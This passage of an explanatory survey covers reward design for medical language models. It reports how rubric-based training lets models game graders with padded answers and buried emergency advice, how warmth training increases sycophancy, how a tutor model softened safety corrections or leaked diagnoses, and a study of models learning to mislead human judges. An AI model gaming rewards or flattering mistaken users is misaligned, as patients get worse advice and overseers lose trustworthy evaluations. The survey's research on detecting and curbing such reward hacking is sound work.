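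Most of that gain was possible without the six attributes. Training the model to imitate questions people had asked on the forum brought accuracy to 85.1%, and training on pairs labelled only "better" and "worse" brought it to 85.8%. Medically useful questions helped more than clear, polite ones. A 3-billion-parameter model reached 86.1% when trained on just the three medical attributes and 81.8% when trained on just the three general ones, though each percentage point here represents only three cases.

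The results also show that a grader's approval of a question may be only weak evidence of a correct diagnosis. Li and colleagues combined the attributes in several ways and had GPT-4o compare the resulting questions with those of the untrained model.

| Version of the 3-billion-parameter model | Questions preferred to the untrained model's | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models for each attribute, then merged | 64.8% | 86.8% |
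| One model trained on all pairs together | 97.3% | 84.8% |
| Reward models for each attribute, then merged | 98.0% | 84.4% |

Medical experts also preferred the last version's questions 86.3% of the time, so GPT-4o was not simply wrong about them. The difference in diagnoses was seven cases, too few to show that these questions were worse. But if approval measured how useful the questions were for diagnosis, a rise of more than 30 points should have produced some visible benefit.

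Li and colleagues blame the simulator, whose patients know only what real forum users happened to mention, so a better question often gets no answer. They also put the ceiling on accuracy at 86.75%, the score with complete information. Their best models slightly exceeded it, which they attribute to questions that guide the reasoning. But the 88.1% model beat the ceiling by only four cases, so chance is an equally good explanation. Either way, training can't reward a model for asking more questions when the simulated patient has no more information to give.

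### Penalties for skipped reasoning

A cheaper approach is to reward the right answer and subtract points for visible signs of cheating. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, did this for multiple-choice medical questions, on which small models had learned to state an answer without reasoning or to put their reasoning in the wrong place. Their reward was:

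*R* = correctness − 0.5 × answer given away − 0.3 × text in the wrong place

A program computes the first penalty by comparing the reasoning with stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". The second applies when the model writes too much before the reasoning section.

On exam questions like those in training, Qwen2.5-3B showed either fault in 5% of its answers when trained with the penalties, compared with 23% when trained without them. For Llama 3.2-3B, the rates were 6% and 11%. On less familiar health questions, Qwen's rate was again lower with the penalties, but Llama's was higher (36% instead of 32%) and its accuracy was lower (15% instead of 20%). Each test set had only 200 questions. The researchers also measured the faults with the same kind of check used to apply the penalties in training, so the improvement may partly reflect the models learning to avoid that check.

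Both penalties concern form. Neither would apply to the invented explanation for Wendi's swelling, because it has several steps in the right place and contains none of the stock phrases.

### Convincing people who cannot check

Human judges do not automatically solve the problem. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues argued in 2024 that ordinary training on human approval makes models better at convincing people without making them right more often. Their experiments covered questions about long stories and programming tasks, not medicine. Other researchers often cited these experiments as a natural example of the danger.

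Researchers who later inspected the code found serious flaws in the set-up. In the story task, the program cut each story to 482 tokens, which usually left out the information the model needed to answer. The reward model, which stood in for human judges during training, was never given the story, so it could score arguments only on whether they sounded good. When the researchers repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter about 98% of the time. With a newer model, full stories and room to reason, accuracy rose along with the reward.

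The critics repeated only one setting and did not redo the tests with people. Their fix also changed several things at once. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy was much lower, but the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy fell, did not return. Wen and colleagues replied that a judge without the story is realistic because real judges often lack the time to read a long source. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about normal training, but it illustrates what can happen when neither the model nor the judge has the facts.

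A patient rating a doctor is much like a judge who doesn't have the story. Wendi can tell whether the doctor model was kind and whether its explanation made sense, but she doesn't know that her pill can cause swelling. In the Oxford study, many lay people left a relevant condition out of their final answers even though the model had mentioned it. They may have forgotten or misunderstood it rather than judged it wrong, and they did not rate right and wrong answers side by side. Still, such users are unlikely to judge reliably which doctor model got the diagnosis right.

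## How adding up criteria lets easy points replace the key decision

Even if a grader judges every criterion correctly, training still needs a single number. Most rubric-based training gets it by adding up points, which *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls explicit aggregation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the usual formula, which matches HealthBench's scoring:

*R* = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ positive *w*ᵢ

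Here *w*ᵢ is a criterion's weight, and *s*ᵢ is 1 if the criterion applies and 0 if it doesn't. A total below 0 counts as 0.

In this version of the "indigestion" example, the man mentions the sweating and the arm pain in his first message. The rubric and the three answers in this table are invented.

| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Long answer, no ambulance | Long answer, ambulance last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
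| Says that this may be a heart attack | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Tells him to call an ambulance now | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Tells him not to drive himself | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Lists other possible causes | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Explains which tests a doctor may order | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Advises on meals and alcohol | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Suggests a follow-up visit | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Reward | 40 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

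Calling an ambulance has the highest weight in the rubric, yet the answer that leaves it out beats the short answer, because four harmless extras add 18 points and compensate for the omission. The third answer gets full marks, although a frightened man may stop reading before its last paragraph.

The expected reward shows why training drifts towards the extras. If the model's answers meet criterion *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, and no criterion is negative, then

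expected *R* = Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

Raising the chance that the model advises calling an ambulance from 50% to 70% adds 0.2 × 10/40, or 0.05, to the expected score. Raising the chance that it gives the advice on meals from 20% to 100% adds 0.8 × 4/40, or 0.08. The model can get the larger gain just by adding a sentence that fits almost any stomach complaint, while the smaller gain requires it to get better at recognising an emergency behind a misleading complaint.

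Real rubrics contain even easier points. One training question in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its rubric has 32 criteria, including 10 points for listing concrete urgent warning signs and 8 for stating that the pain began after a car accident, which the model can copy from the question.

All this shows only that the reward is misspecified. Whether training finds the cheap points takes an experiment.

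### Higher coverage, worse decisions

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on medical questions with summed rubrics, running each training setup three times for 300 steps. Doubao-mini graded answers during training, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the finished models on HealthBench.

Rubric coverage, the score on each conversation's own checklist, rose from 26.6 to 32.1 for the 4B model. Appropriateness, the score on the physicians' held-out criteria, fell from 54.1 to 26.0 for the 4B model and from 62.5 to 29.5 for the 8B model. A developer who looked only at coverage, which most published work reports, would have concluded that the training had worked.

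The trained 4B model wrote about 11,700 characters per answer, up from 3,000 before training. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One was that the referral should not be so wordy or indirect that it could distract the user from seeking care. The other was that the answer should ask for the facts needed to tell whether this was an emergency, or give advice for each likely situation. In another case, the model wrote 2,165 characters before first telling the user to call 911.

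Graders without a rubric also preferred the untrained model. The researchers showed two graders pairs of anonymous answers in both orders and left out ties and inconsistent verdicts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model in 65.7% of the remaining medical pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 93.6%. Both graders had instructions to consider unnecessary length, which put long answers at a disadvantage, but also to consider whether the answer was useful and fitted the user's situation.

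The size of the fall depends heavily on the grader, as these appropriateness scores for the 4B model show. The last column gives the scores for ProRubric, the remedy described below.

| Grader | Untrained | Trained on the sum | Trained with ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 | 20.3 |
| Doubao-lite | 78.0 | 69.8 | 75.9 |

When graded by Doubao-lite, from the same family as the training grader, the loss was only 8 points. On nearly half of the physicians' positive criteria, Doubao-lite passed the trained model's answer and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not, compared with about a quarter before training. Some of the trained model's gains therefore probably come from wording that this family of graders credits too easily. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians' verdicts almost as well as the average physician did (0.62 against 0.65, where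 1 is perfect), and equally well on emergency referrals. It did worst on the criteria for complex responses (0.45 against 0.57). All three graders ranked the models in the same order, so the direction of the result is much more certain than the size of the 28-point drop.

In a second set of runs, most of the decline in appropriateness came early, with scores falling from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps and reaching 23.8 at step 300. A separate experiment suggests that stopping when checklist scores peak would be far too late. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics and had a stronger grader score its answers to the hardest HealthBench questions every 20 steps. That score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score kept rising to 72%. The models and questions differ from those in *Scoring Higher,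 Answering Worse*, so the step numbers aren't directly comparable, but checklist scores can evidently keep rising long after the decisions have got worse.

### Testing the reward with edited answers

If easy points cause the fall, the reward should already favour them before training. The researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions, edited each one in several ways and recorded how the summed reward changed on a 100-point scale. The examples in the table are invented and use the case of the baby with a fever.

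| Edit | Example | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analysing it | Add "Meningitis is one possible cause." | +7.3 |
| Name only the topic | Add "Infections are worth considering." | −0.4 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | Add "Ask for a CT scan of her head." | +0.3 |
| Drop the key advice | Delete "Take her to a doctor today." | −0.9 |
| Paraphrase | Reword the answer | +1.1 |

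Paraphrasing an answer changes its reward by about one point, and deleting the key advice lowers the reward by no more than that. If the effects add up, naming one more disease while deleting the key advice raises the reward by 6.4 points.

Dropping the advice may lower the reward so little partly because deleting one sentence seldom removes a recommendation completely, and other sentences may still satisfy the criterion. Whatever the cause, keeping the most important sentence adds almost nothing to the model's reward.

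Adding correct, relevant but unrequested material raised the reward by 22.7 points, three times as much as naming an item did. It also made answers more repetitive or padded, and the share of answers that passed a separate test for including only helpful material fell by 25 percentage points.

### Length, grader, data and KL penalty

Answer length is the obvious possible cause of the missing decisions, but shortening the answers alone didn't restore them. Halving the maximum length made the trained model's answers 42% shorter, but appropriateness barely changed (27.1 instead of 26.0). These answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the test doesn't rule out length as a cause.

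They also tried a KL penalty, which penalises the model for moving away from its behaviour before training. Small penalties lowered coverage and barely changed appropriateness. A large one restored appropriateness to 49.3, but coverage was only 28.4 because the model had learned little.

The training questions don't seem to be at fault either. The researchers trained the model to imitate ready-made answers from RubricHub, which also supplied the medical questions and rubrics. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, well above the untrained model, and the HealthBench score matched that of the best rubric-trained model. Each ready-made answer had the highest rubric score among six candidates, so mild selection by a rubric did no visible harm. Imitation did, however, lower accuracy on MedQA, a set of licensing exam questions, by 5.7 points.

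In the most surprising control, the researchers tripled the weight of every criterion tagged as critical, gave no points for formatting or duplicate criteria, and subtracted points when an answer met a criterion that asked for needless tests. If all criteria had started with equal weights, these changes would have raised the critical ones from 13.5% to about 38% of the positive points. Appropriateness was 25.3, no better than before the changes.

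Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, offer a possible explanation, though they didn't study this experiment. They show that a criterion's real influence on the sum is

stated weight × (average score when the criterion is truly met − average score when it isn't)

If the physicians actually require a clear referral, but the grader gives a buried one the same credit, the difference in brackets is close to zero, so multiplying it by three adds little.

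### Why medicine suffers most

The researchers also trained models on science questions, general dialogue and writing tasks. To compare the four subjects, they scored answers on four general criteria: the answer deals with the main request first, suits the user's situation, includes only helpful material, and separates what is known from what is uncertain. The table shows how that score changed after training on summed rubrics, along with two results of the edit test.

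| Subject | Change in appropriateness | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

In medicine, the model can earn points both by just naming items and by adding substantive but unrequested material. Meeting the science criteria takes work, such as deriving a threshold energy from a conservation law, and in 195 of 300 science answers, naming an item didn't change the reward. The science model had to add substance, which made its answers longer and less focused but more complete.

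Whether that makes a science answer worse is partly a matter of taste. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 blind science comparisons, even though it gave that model lower marks for focus. GPT-5.6-luna mostly preferred the untrained model in science, and both graders preferred it in medicine.

The results for writing don't fit this explanation. The writing rubrics reward added material nearly as much as the medical ones do, yet the answers improved, and the researchers don't settle on a reason. Perhaps a story or essay has no single decision for extra material to obscure. The number of criteria per question also differs, from about 7.5 in science to around 30 in the other subjects, so comparing four subjects can't show whether the explanation is right.

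### Groups that count only as a whole

The remedy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, called ProRubric, keeps the requirements and changes the way points add up. Before training, a language model sorts each checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of medical care, such as ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

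*R* = Σ *W*ₖ*S*ₖ / Σ *W*ₖ

*W*ₖ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in group *k*. *S*ₖ is the product of the group's verdicts, so one verdict of 0 makes *S*ₖ 0. If a criterion describes a fault, its verdict is 1 when the answer avoids that fault.

In the heart attack rubric, the first three criteria form a triage group worth 6 + 10 + 6 = 22 points. The long answer that leaves out the ambulance mentions a possible heart attack but fails the other two criteria, so its triage score is 1 × 0 × 0 = 0 and it loses the 6 points it had. If the other four criteria form two groups, one for causes and tests (10 points) and one for meals and follow-up (8 points), the answer earns full marks in both, for a total of 18 out of 40.

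ProRubric also gives each group a failure clause. If an answer triggers the clause, the group earns nothing, whatever else the answer contains. For the triage group, the clause could be "fails if the instruction to call an ambulance comes after less urgent advice".

| Rule | Short answer | Long answer, no ambulance | Long answer, ambulance last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
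| Groups | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Groups with failure clause | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The short answer wins only under the last rule, and only because triage is worth more than half the points. ProRubric still adds up the groups, so if the two other groups had been worth 23 points instead of 18, both long answers would have beaten the short one again.

Grouping can also weaken the reward for the key decision. If the model meets the criteria independently of one another, a better chance of advising an ambulance raises the expected reward at the rate

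22/40 × (chance of naming the heart attack) × (chance of warning him not to drive)

If each chance is 90%, the rate is 0.45, compared with 10/40, or 0.25, under the plain sum. But if only 20% of the model's answers warn him not to drive, the rate falls to 0.10. A group should therefore contain only requirements whose absence means the stage has failed. ProRubric's rubric for the car accident doesn't fully follow this rule, because its emergency group fails an answer that sends the user to urgent care but doesn't tell them to avoid food and drink.

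With ProRubric training, the 4B model scored 36.8 on appropriateness, compared with 26.0 with the plain sum, and the 8B model scored 45.8, compared with 29.5. The 4B model's coverage score, 35.0, was also higher than with the plain sum. The ProRubric-trained model answered the question about the baby's fever in 5,277 characters and met both of the physicians' criteria.

Both models remained well below their untrained versions, which scored 54.1 and 62.5. ProRubric recovered less than 40% of the 4B model's loss. Its answers still averaged 9,800 characters, and the two blind graders disagreed about whether they were better than the untrained model's. In the edit test, adding a needless test now lowered the score by 5.8 points, but deleting the key advice lowered it by only 2.2. One likely reason is that many of the edited answers already failed the relevant group, so they had no points from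 it to lose. Adding a moderate KL penalty gave a better balance, with appropriateness at 48.0 and coverage at 30.5.

The researchers also tried simpler changes to the 4B model's reward.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Original criteria, grouped but not rewritten | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
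| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Partial credit worked about as well as strict all-or-nothing grouping, so the strictness isn't essential. Groups aren't essential either. In medicine, a grader that read the whole checklist and gave one score from 1 to 10 did as well as ProRubric, with much less preparation. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model from the Korean company NAVER that used such an overall score in one stage of training and a weighted sum in the next. With a single all-or-nothing group, about two thirds of the sets of attempts that GRPO compared had identical rewards, so the model learned nothing from them.

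Other developers protect the key decision with stricter rules, much like the vetoes in some doctor models' rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models on questions about images and set the whole reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test for health assistants, requires a safety score of 1 whenever the assistant misses emergency symptoms, no matter what else it does well.

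Strict rules can backfire when the grader makes mistakes. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, linked criteria that depend on one another, so that credit for citing evidence, for example, depends on getting the facts right. With strict gating, where the dependent criterion earns nothing if the first one fails, a small model scored 54.6 on 500 HealthBench conversations, below the 56.7 it reached with a plain sum. A softer rule reached 62.9. It multiplies the dependent criterion's score by

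*q* + (1 − *q*) × λ

where *q* is the estimated probability that the first criterion holds and λ is the share of credit that survives if it fails. With *q* = 0.1 and λ = 0.2, a score of 0.9 shrinks to about 0.25. One wrong verdict on the first criterion then reduces the credit without wiping it out. These scores combine all of HealthBench's criteria for a conversation, so they don't show whether the softer rule also protects appropriateness.

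Yang and colleagues still add up the criteria but leave out a random 30 to 50% of them at each step, so that no shortcut earns points every time. For their 8B medical model, leaving out about half raised the average score from the stronger grader late in training from 28.2% to 30.1%. The peak score hardly changed, so the method mostly slows the decline after the peak.

When the answers are fixed, how the criteria are added up seems to matter much less. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the grader's verdicts the same, varied only the weighting and grouping, and found no consistent improvement in evaluation. This may not hold in training, where the model adapts its answers to the score.

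### Missing criteria as a rival explanation

Mahmoud and colleagues found the same reversal earlier, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, and explained it differently. They used the strong grader for medical training, then had a panel of three frontier models compare answers from before and after it. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. Since the training used the strong grader, exploitation of a weak one can't be the main cause.

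The same three models also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Under the scoring instructions, a long answer with several errors should score below a short, fully accurate one. This rule may have widened the gap in the overall rating, but it less readily explains the drop in factual correctness, which is a more serious fault than wordiness.

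Mahmoud and colleagues blame what the rubrics leave out. They sorted 12,956 criteria by what the grader has to check. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something had 90.2% of the weight, and criteria against errors or unwanted content had only 8.6%. A rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way it could be false, bloated or beside the point. During training, the share of content criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share they met of criteria against errors or unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more claims, including more false ones. The researchers acknowledge that these are correlations, and they didn't train on rubrics with more criteria against errors.

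The first explanation is that the rubric contains the right criteria but lets points for easy ones make up for failing the important one. The second is that it lacks criteria against padding, errors and buried advice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* partly tests both by adding one criterion to every rubric: the answer must address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. The table shows the 4B model's appropriateness.

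| Reward | Original criteria | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| One overall score | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Adding the missing criterion while keeping the sum gained 8.2 points, and grouping the original criteria without rewriting them gained 8.9. Combining the two changes worked better than either alone. These results suggest that both explanations are partly right. GPT-5.6-luna's scores support the first explanation somewhat more, since grouping gained about 8 points and the added criterion gained 3.6.

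However, the added criterion requires nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria used to measure the result, so an improvement is unsurprising. It also seems to work mainly by discouraging long answers. The training grader marked the criterion unmet for 54.0% of the untrained model's answers. That rose to 81.7% when the researchers added rubric terms to the answers, but only to 57.1% when they deleted the key sentence.

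In a better experiment, doctors who haven't seen the test criteria would write criteria against false claims, padding and buried advice. Researchers could then train models on rubrics that include a growing number of these criteria, once with a plain sum and once with groups. If missing criteria are the main cause, models trained with the plain sum should catch up with the others as the rubrics become more complete. They should stay behind if the main cause is compensation, because a model can offset a new penalty with more extras.

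Counting factual errors is another way to tell the explanations apart. Grouping criteria can't penalise a false claim that no criterion or failure clause covers. So if missing criteria are the problem, a model trained on the same criteria in grouped form should still make more false claims than the untrained model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports exam accuracy but doesn't count false claims in the answers.

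### Added content and empathy

Both studies trained models to write a single reply to a written question or conversation, with no patient simulator. Such a model can't ask whether the baby is two weeks or two years old, so covering every possibility is more reasonable than it would be in a consultation, where a doctor model could ask. Summed rewards could still reward the wrong behavior in a consultation, but these experiments don't test that.

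These results also provide little evidence that empathy displaces the key decision. None of the edits in the edit test made an answer warmer. In the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues sorted, criteria for style and communication had 11.3% of the weight, and the share of them that answers met rose only from 54.2% to 59.9%. The share rose more for criteria that asked for lists of named items (from 28.0% to 46.1%) and for safety reminders, such as advice to see a doctor (from 25.6% to 60.4%). The decision is displaced mostly by additional diseases, tests and warnings.

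Rubric training can even correct an answer that is kind but incomplete. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) describes a woman who has had severe mood swings every day since giving birth a month earlier. The untrained model reassured her warmly but didn't ask about self-harm or tell her when to seek emergency help. After training, the model kept its supportive tone and did both. The rubric gave 10 points for the emergency advice and took away 10 if it was missing, so the key decision was an easy way to earn points, with a single sentence making a 20-point difference. The researchers chose this case to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often training has this effect.

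## What training directly for warmth and empathy does to accuracy

Tone counted for so little in those rubrics that the experiments can't show what happens when a developer deliberately trains a model to be warm. Several groups have now tried it, and they disagree about how much it reduces accuracy. The question is hard to settle partly because "empathy" can mean an attitude that gets a patient to talk, or just a set of phrases that a grader recognises.

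### Empathy that uncovers facts

Suppose the man with "indigestion" took cocaine before dinner and is ashamed of it. He may admit it to a doctor who seems kind but deny it to one who seems likely to judge him. Cocaine can cause a heart attack, so empathy would then lead to a better diagnosis. *From Generation to Collaboration* (Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research linking doctors' empathy to trust, patient engagement and adherence to medical advice. Fuller disclosure would be consistent with those findings, but Luo and colleagues did not measure it.

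A grader can give points for empathy even when the empathetic remark uncovers nothing about the patient's condition. "I'm so sorry, that sounds frightening" sounds equally kind whether the doctor model follows it with a good question or with advice to take an antacid. Wendi, a simulated patient, names her pill only when the doctor model asks for the name, so warmth alone can raise its communication score in her case but not its diagnosis score.

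A developer who wants empathy to help with diagnosis could write cases in which the patient reveals the decisive fact only after the doctor model responds to the patient's worry. Rewarding a correct diagnosis would then also reward the empathy needed to reach it, and the reward function would need fewer separate points for sympathetic wording.

### Training on warmer answers

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) ran the best-known experiment on warmth, published in *Nature* as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and told GPT-4o to rewrite every reply to sound warmer while preserving its exact meaning, content and factual accuracy. They compared 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals, then trained Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o to imitate the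 warm replies.

The test consisted of 1,625 questions with checkable answers, including 500 MedQA exam questions reworded as everyday requests about a brother or a daughter. The five models' average error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on questions about common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase on plain questions was 7.4.

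The researchers also added sentences in which the user expressed a feeling, an attitude toward the model, or a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France.

| Added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Deference to the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

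These estimates come from several statistical models, one of which estimates the gap on plain questions at 6.8, so small differences between rows mean little. But the gap clearly widened for users who were sad and for users who were mistaken, and many patients are both. The Oxford Internet Institute's page on *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) gives a medical example. Most models call it a hoax when asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, but a warm model began its answer with "Coughing is an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack".

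Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the extra errors. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models' answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the extra errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Instructing models to be warm, instead of training them to be, produced similar but smaller and less consistent drops in accuracy.

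In the most important control, the researchers trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o to be cold, using the same replies rewritten in a direct, concise and emotionally neutral style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. If training on these conversations were itself harmful, the cold models should have got worse too. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), included this control for only two models, and its title was broader than the later version's.

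### A missing control

Cold replies are more direct than warm ones, as well as less kind. Ibrahim and colleagues did not train any model on the original, unrewritten replies, but Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) did in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. Using 15,870 conversations from the same kind of public collection, they trained three small models on the original replies and, separately, on warm versions. The table shows the models' accuracy.

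| Model | Test | Before training | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MedQA | 59% | 57% | 56% |
| Qwen3-8B | MedQA | 66% | 63% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | MedQA | 68% | 58% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Trivia | 66% | 64% | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B | Trivia | 54% | 49% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | Trivia | 49% | 35% | 44% |

Training on the warm replies lowered MedQA accuracy about as much as training on the original ones. One point on MedQA is five questions out of 500. On trivia, two of the models lost 4 points more with the warm replies than with the originals, but the third did much better with the warm replies. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes from training on chat conversations that look nothing like the test questions.

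This explanation doesn't account for why Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models, which had trained on the same conversations as the warm ones, largely kept their accuracy. Model size may explain the difference. Shi and colleagues used only small models and about ten times as many conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues trained only their larger models for coldness, and their smallest model, Llama-8b, was the one that lost general knowledge. Small models may lose accuracy after almost any training of this kind, while larger ones lose it mainly after training for warmth. Training the larger models on the original replies would test this.

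The critique also provides little evidence for or against the finding about mistaken users. Shi and colleagues tested for sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of truth), but even before training, their models resisted the user's view in only 4 to 6% of cases, so training could hardly lower that rate.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained the same models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions, with all the answers written warmly. MedQA accuracy stayed within 2 points of its starting level, but all three models did worse on an honesty test, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as true. Llama's score fell from 50% to 27%, Qwen's from 31% to 22% and DeepSeek's from 68% to 55%. When the training material was chat conversations, models trained on warm replies scored higher on honesty than those trained on the original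 replies, by 8 points for Llama, 2 for Qwen and 15 for DeepSeek. The effect of warmth on honesty seems to depend on the training material, though the test has only 125 questions.

Emotional patients can also cause errors in models not trained to be warm. When Shi and colleagues added a sad, angry, happy or desperate remark to medical reasoning questions, accuracy fell in five of six set-ups. The untrained Llama model dropped from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering.

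### Imitation and reward

Ibrahim and colleagues trained their models on rewritten answers using supervised learning, without simulated patient interviews or rewards from a grader. This has two opposite effects on what the study can predict about doctor models.

A model trained to imitate warm answers copies their other habits too, including any softening of bad news, and the training doesn't penalise wrong answers. Reinforcement learning that also rewards a doctor model for correct diagnoses discourages habits that lead to errors, so accuracy may suffer less. However, imitation limits a model to the warmth of its examples, while reinforcement learning can push it further by reinforcing whatever raises the score, including phrases that no human writer would use so often.

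In one preliminary run, Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward centred on empathy and smaller terms for length and quality. The model became more empathetic, but also less honest, worse at recalling facts and slightly more sycophantic. One run of one small model is limited evidence, and this one didn't use simulated patients. A more relevant test would train the same doctor model with and without rewards for soft skills, as Doctor-R1's developers did.

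Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together. Standard exams missed most of the loss of accuracy in their experiments, so to check whether this approach works, a developer should test the doctor model on patients who are upset and wrong about their illness.

### A tutor rewarded for being friendly

In one clinical system, a friendliness reward went wrong during reinforcement learning. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinTutor-R1*, trained a model to tutor groups of medical students. Simulated students discuss a case and question a simulated patient, and the tutor guides them with questions instead of giving answers. In early trials with general rewards for "education quality", the researchers saw two kinds of reward hacking.

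When the reward depended on friendliness or a pleasant mood in the dialogue, the tutor became overly agreeable and sometimes softened or skipped a correction when a student drew a dangerous conclusion. He et al. call this "sycophantic safety avoidance". When the reward depended on whether the group reached the right diagnosis, the tutor simply told the students the diagnosis, which the researchers call the "spoiler shortcut". Rewarding the correct outcome was therefore no safer than rewarding friendliness, because each reward left out something the researchers wanted. They do not report how often either behaviour occurred.

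The final reward adds up scores for structure, analysis and clinical safety. However friendly or instructive the tutor's reply is, a negative score for factual correctness, safety or required format vetoes it and sets the whole reward to −15. The veto applied to 8–12% of attempts early in training and to fewer than 2% later. Some of that decline reflects better formatting rather than safer teaching.

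When the veto was removed from training, the score for medical professionalism and safety on one set of cases fell from 8.26 to 6.92 out of 10, while the scores for teaching strategy (8.33 to 8.30) and managing the group (8.41 to 8.39) barely changed. A developer who looked only at the teaching scores would have missed the loss. But the final reward no longer included friendliness, so this comparison doesn't show that the veto would have fixed the agreeable tutor.

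He and colleagues also planted a mistake in one simulated student's instructions in each of 300 cases. The finished tutor got the student to admit and correct the mistake in the next turn 88.5% of the time. The rate was about the same for premature closure and unsafe proposals, the errors an agreeable tutor would be most likely to let pass. Real students may defend their mistakes more stubbornly than simulated ones.

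### Penalties that change during training

A developer can't veto a fault before knowing about it. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, let a language model look for new faults while training was under way. Their counselling model writes the next reply in a conversation with a patient. Its reward comes from a preference model, which learned from clinical psychologists' choices between pairs of replies. The preference model gives each reply a score *r*, and the predicted chance that a psychologist prefers reply A to reply B is

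1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

A reply that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% predicted chance of being preferred. How much empathy adds to the score depends on the psychologists' choices, and on anything else that happened to go with the replies they liked, rather than on a preset formula.

When the researchers trained on this score alone, it kept rising, but the model's average quality rating on MindEval peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.39 by the end of training. In this benchmark, a judge rates whole counselling conversations with simulated patients on a scale of 1 to 6. After training, about 60% of replies began with "Okay", compared with almost none before.

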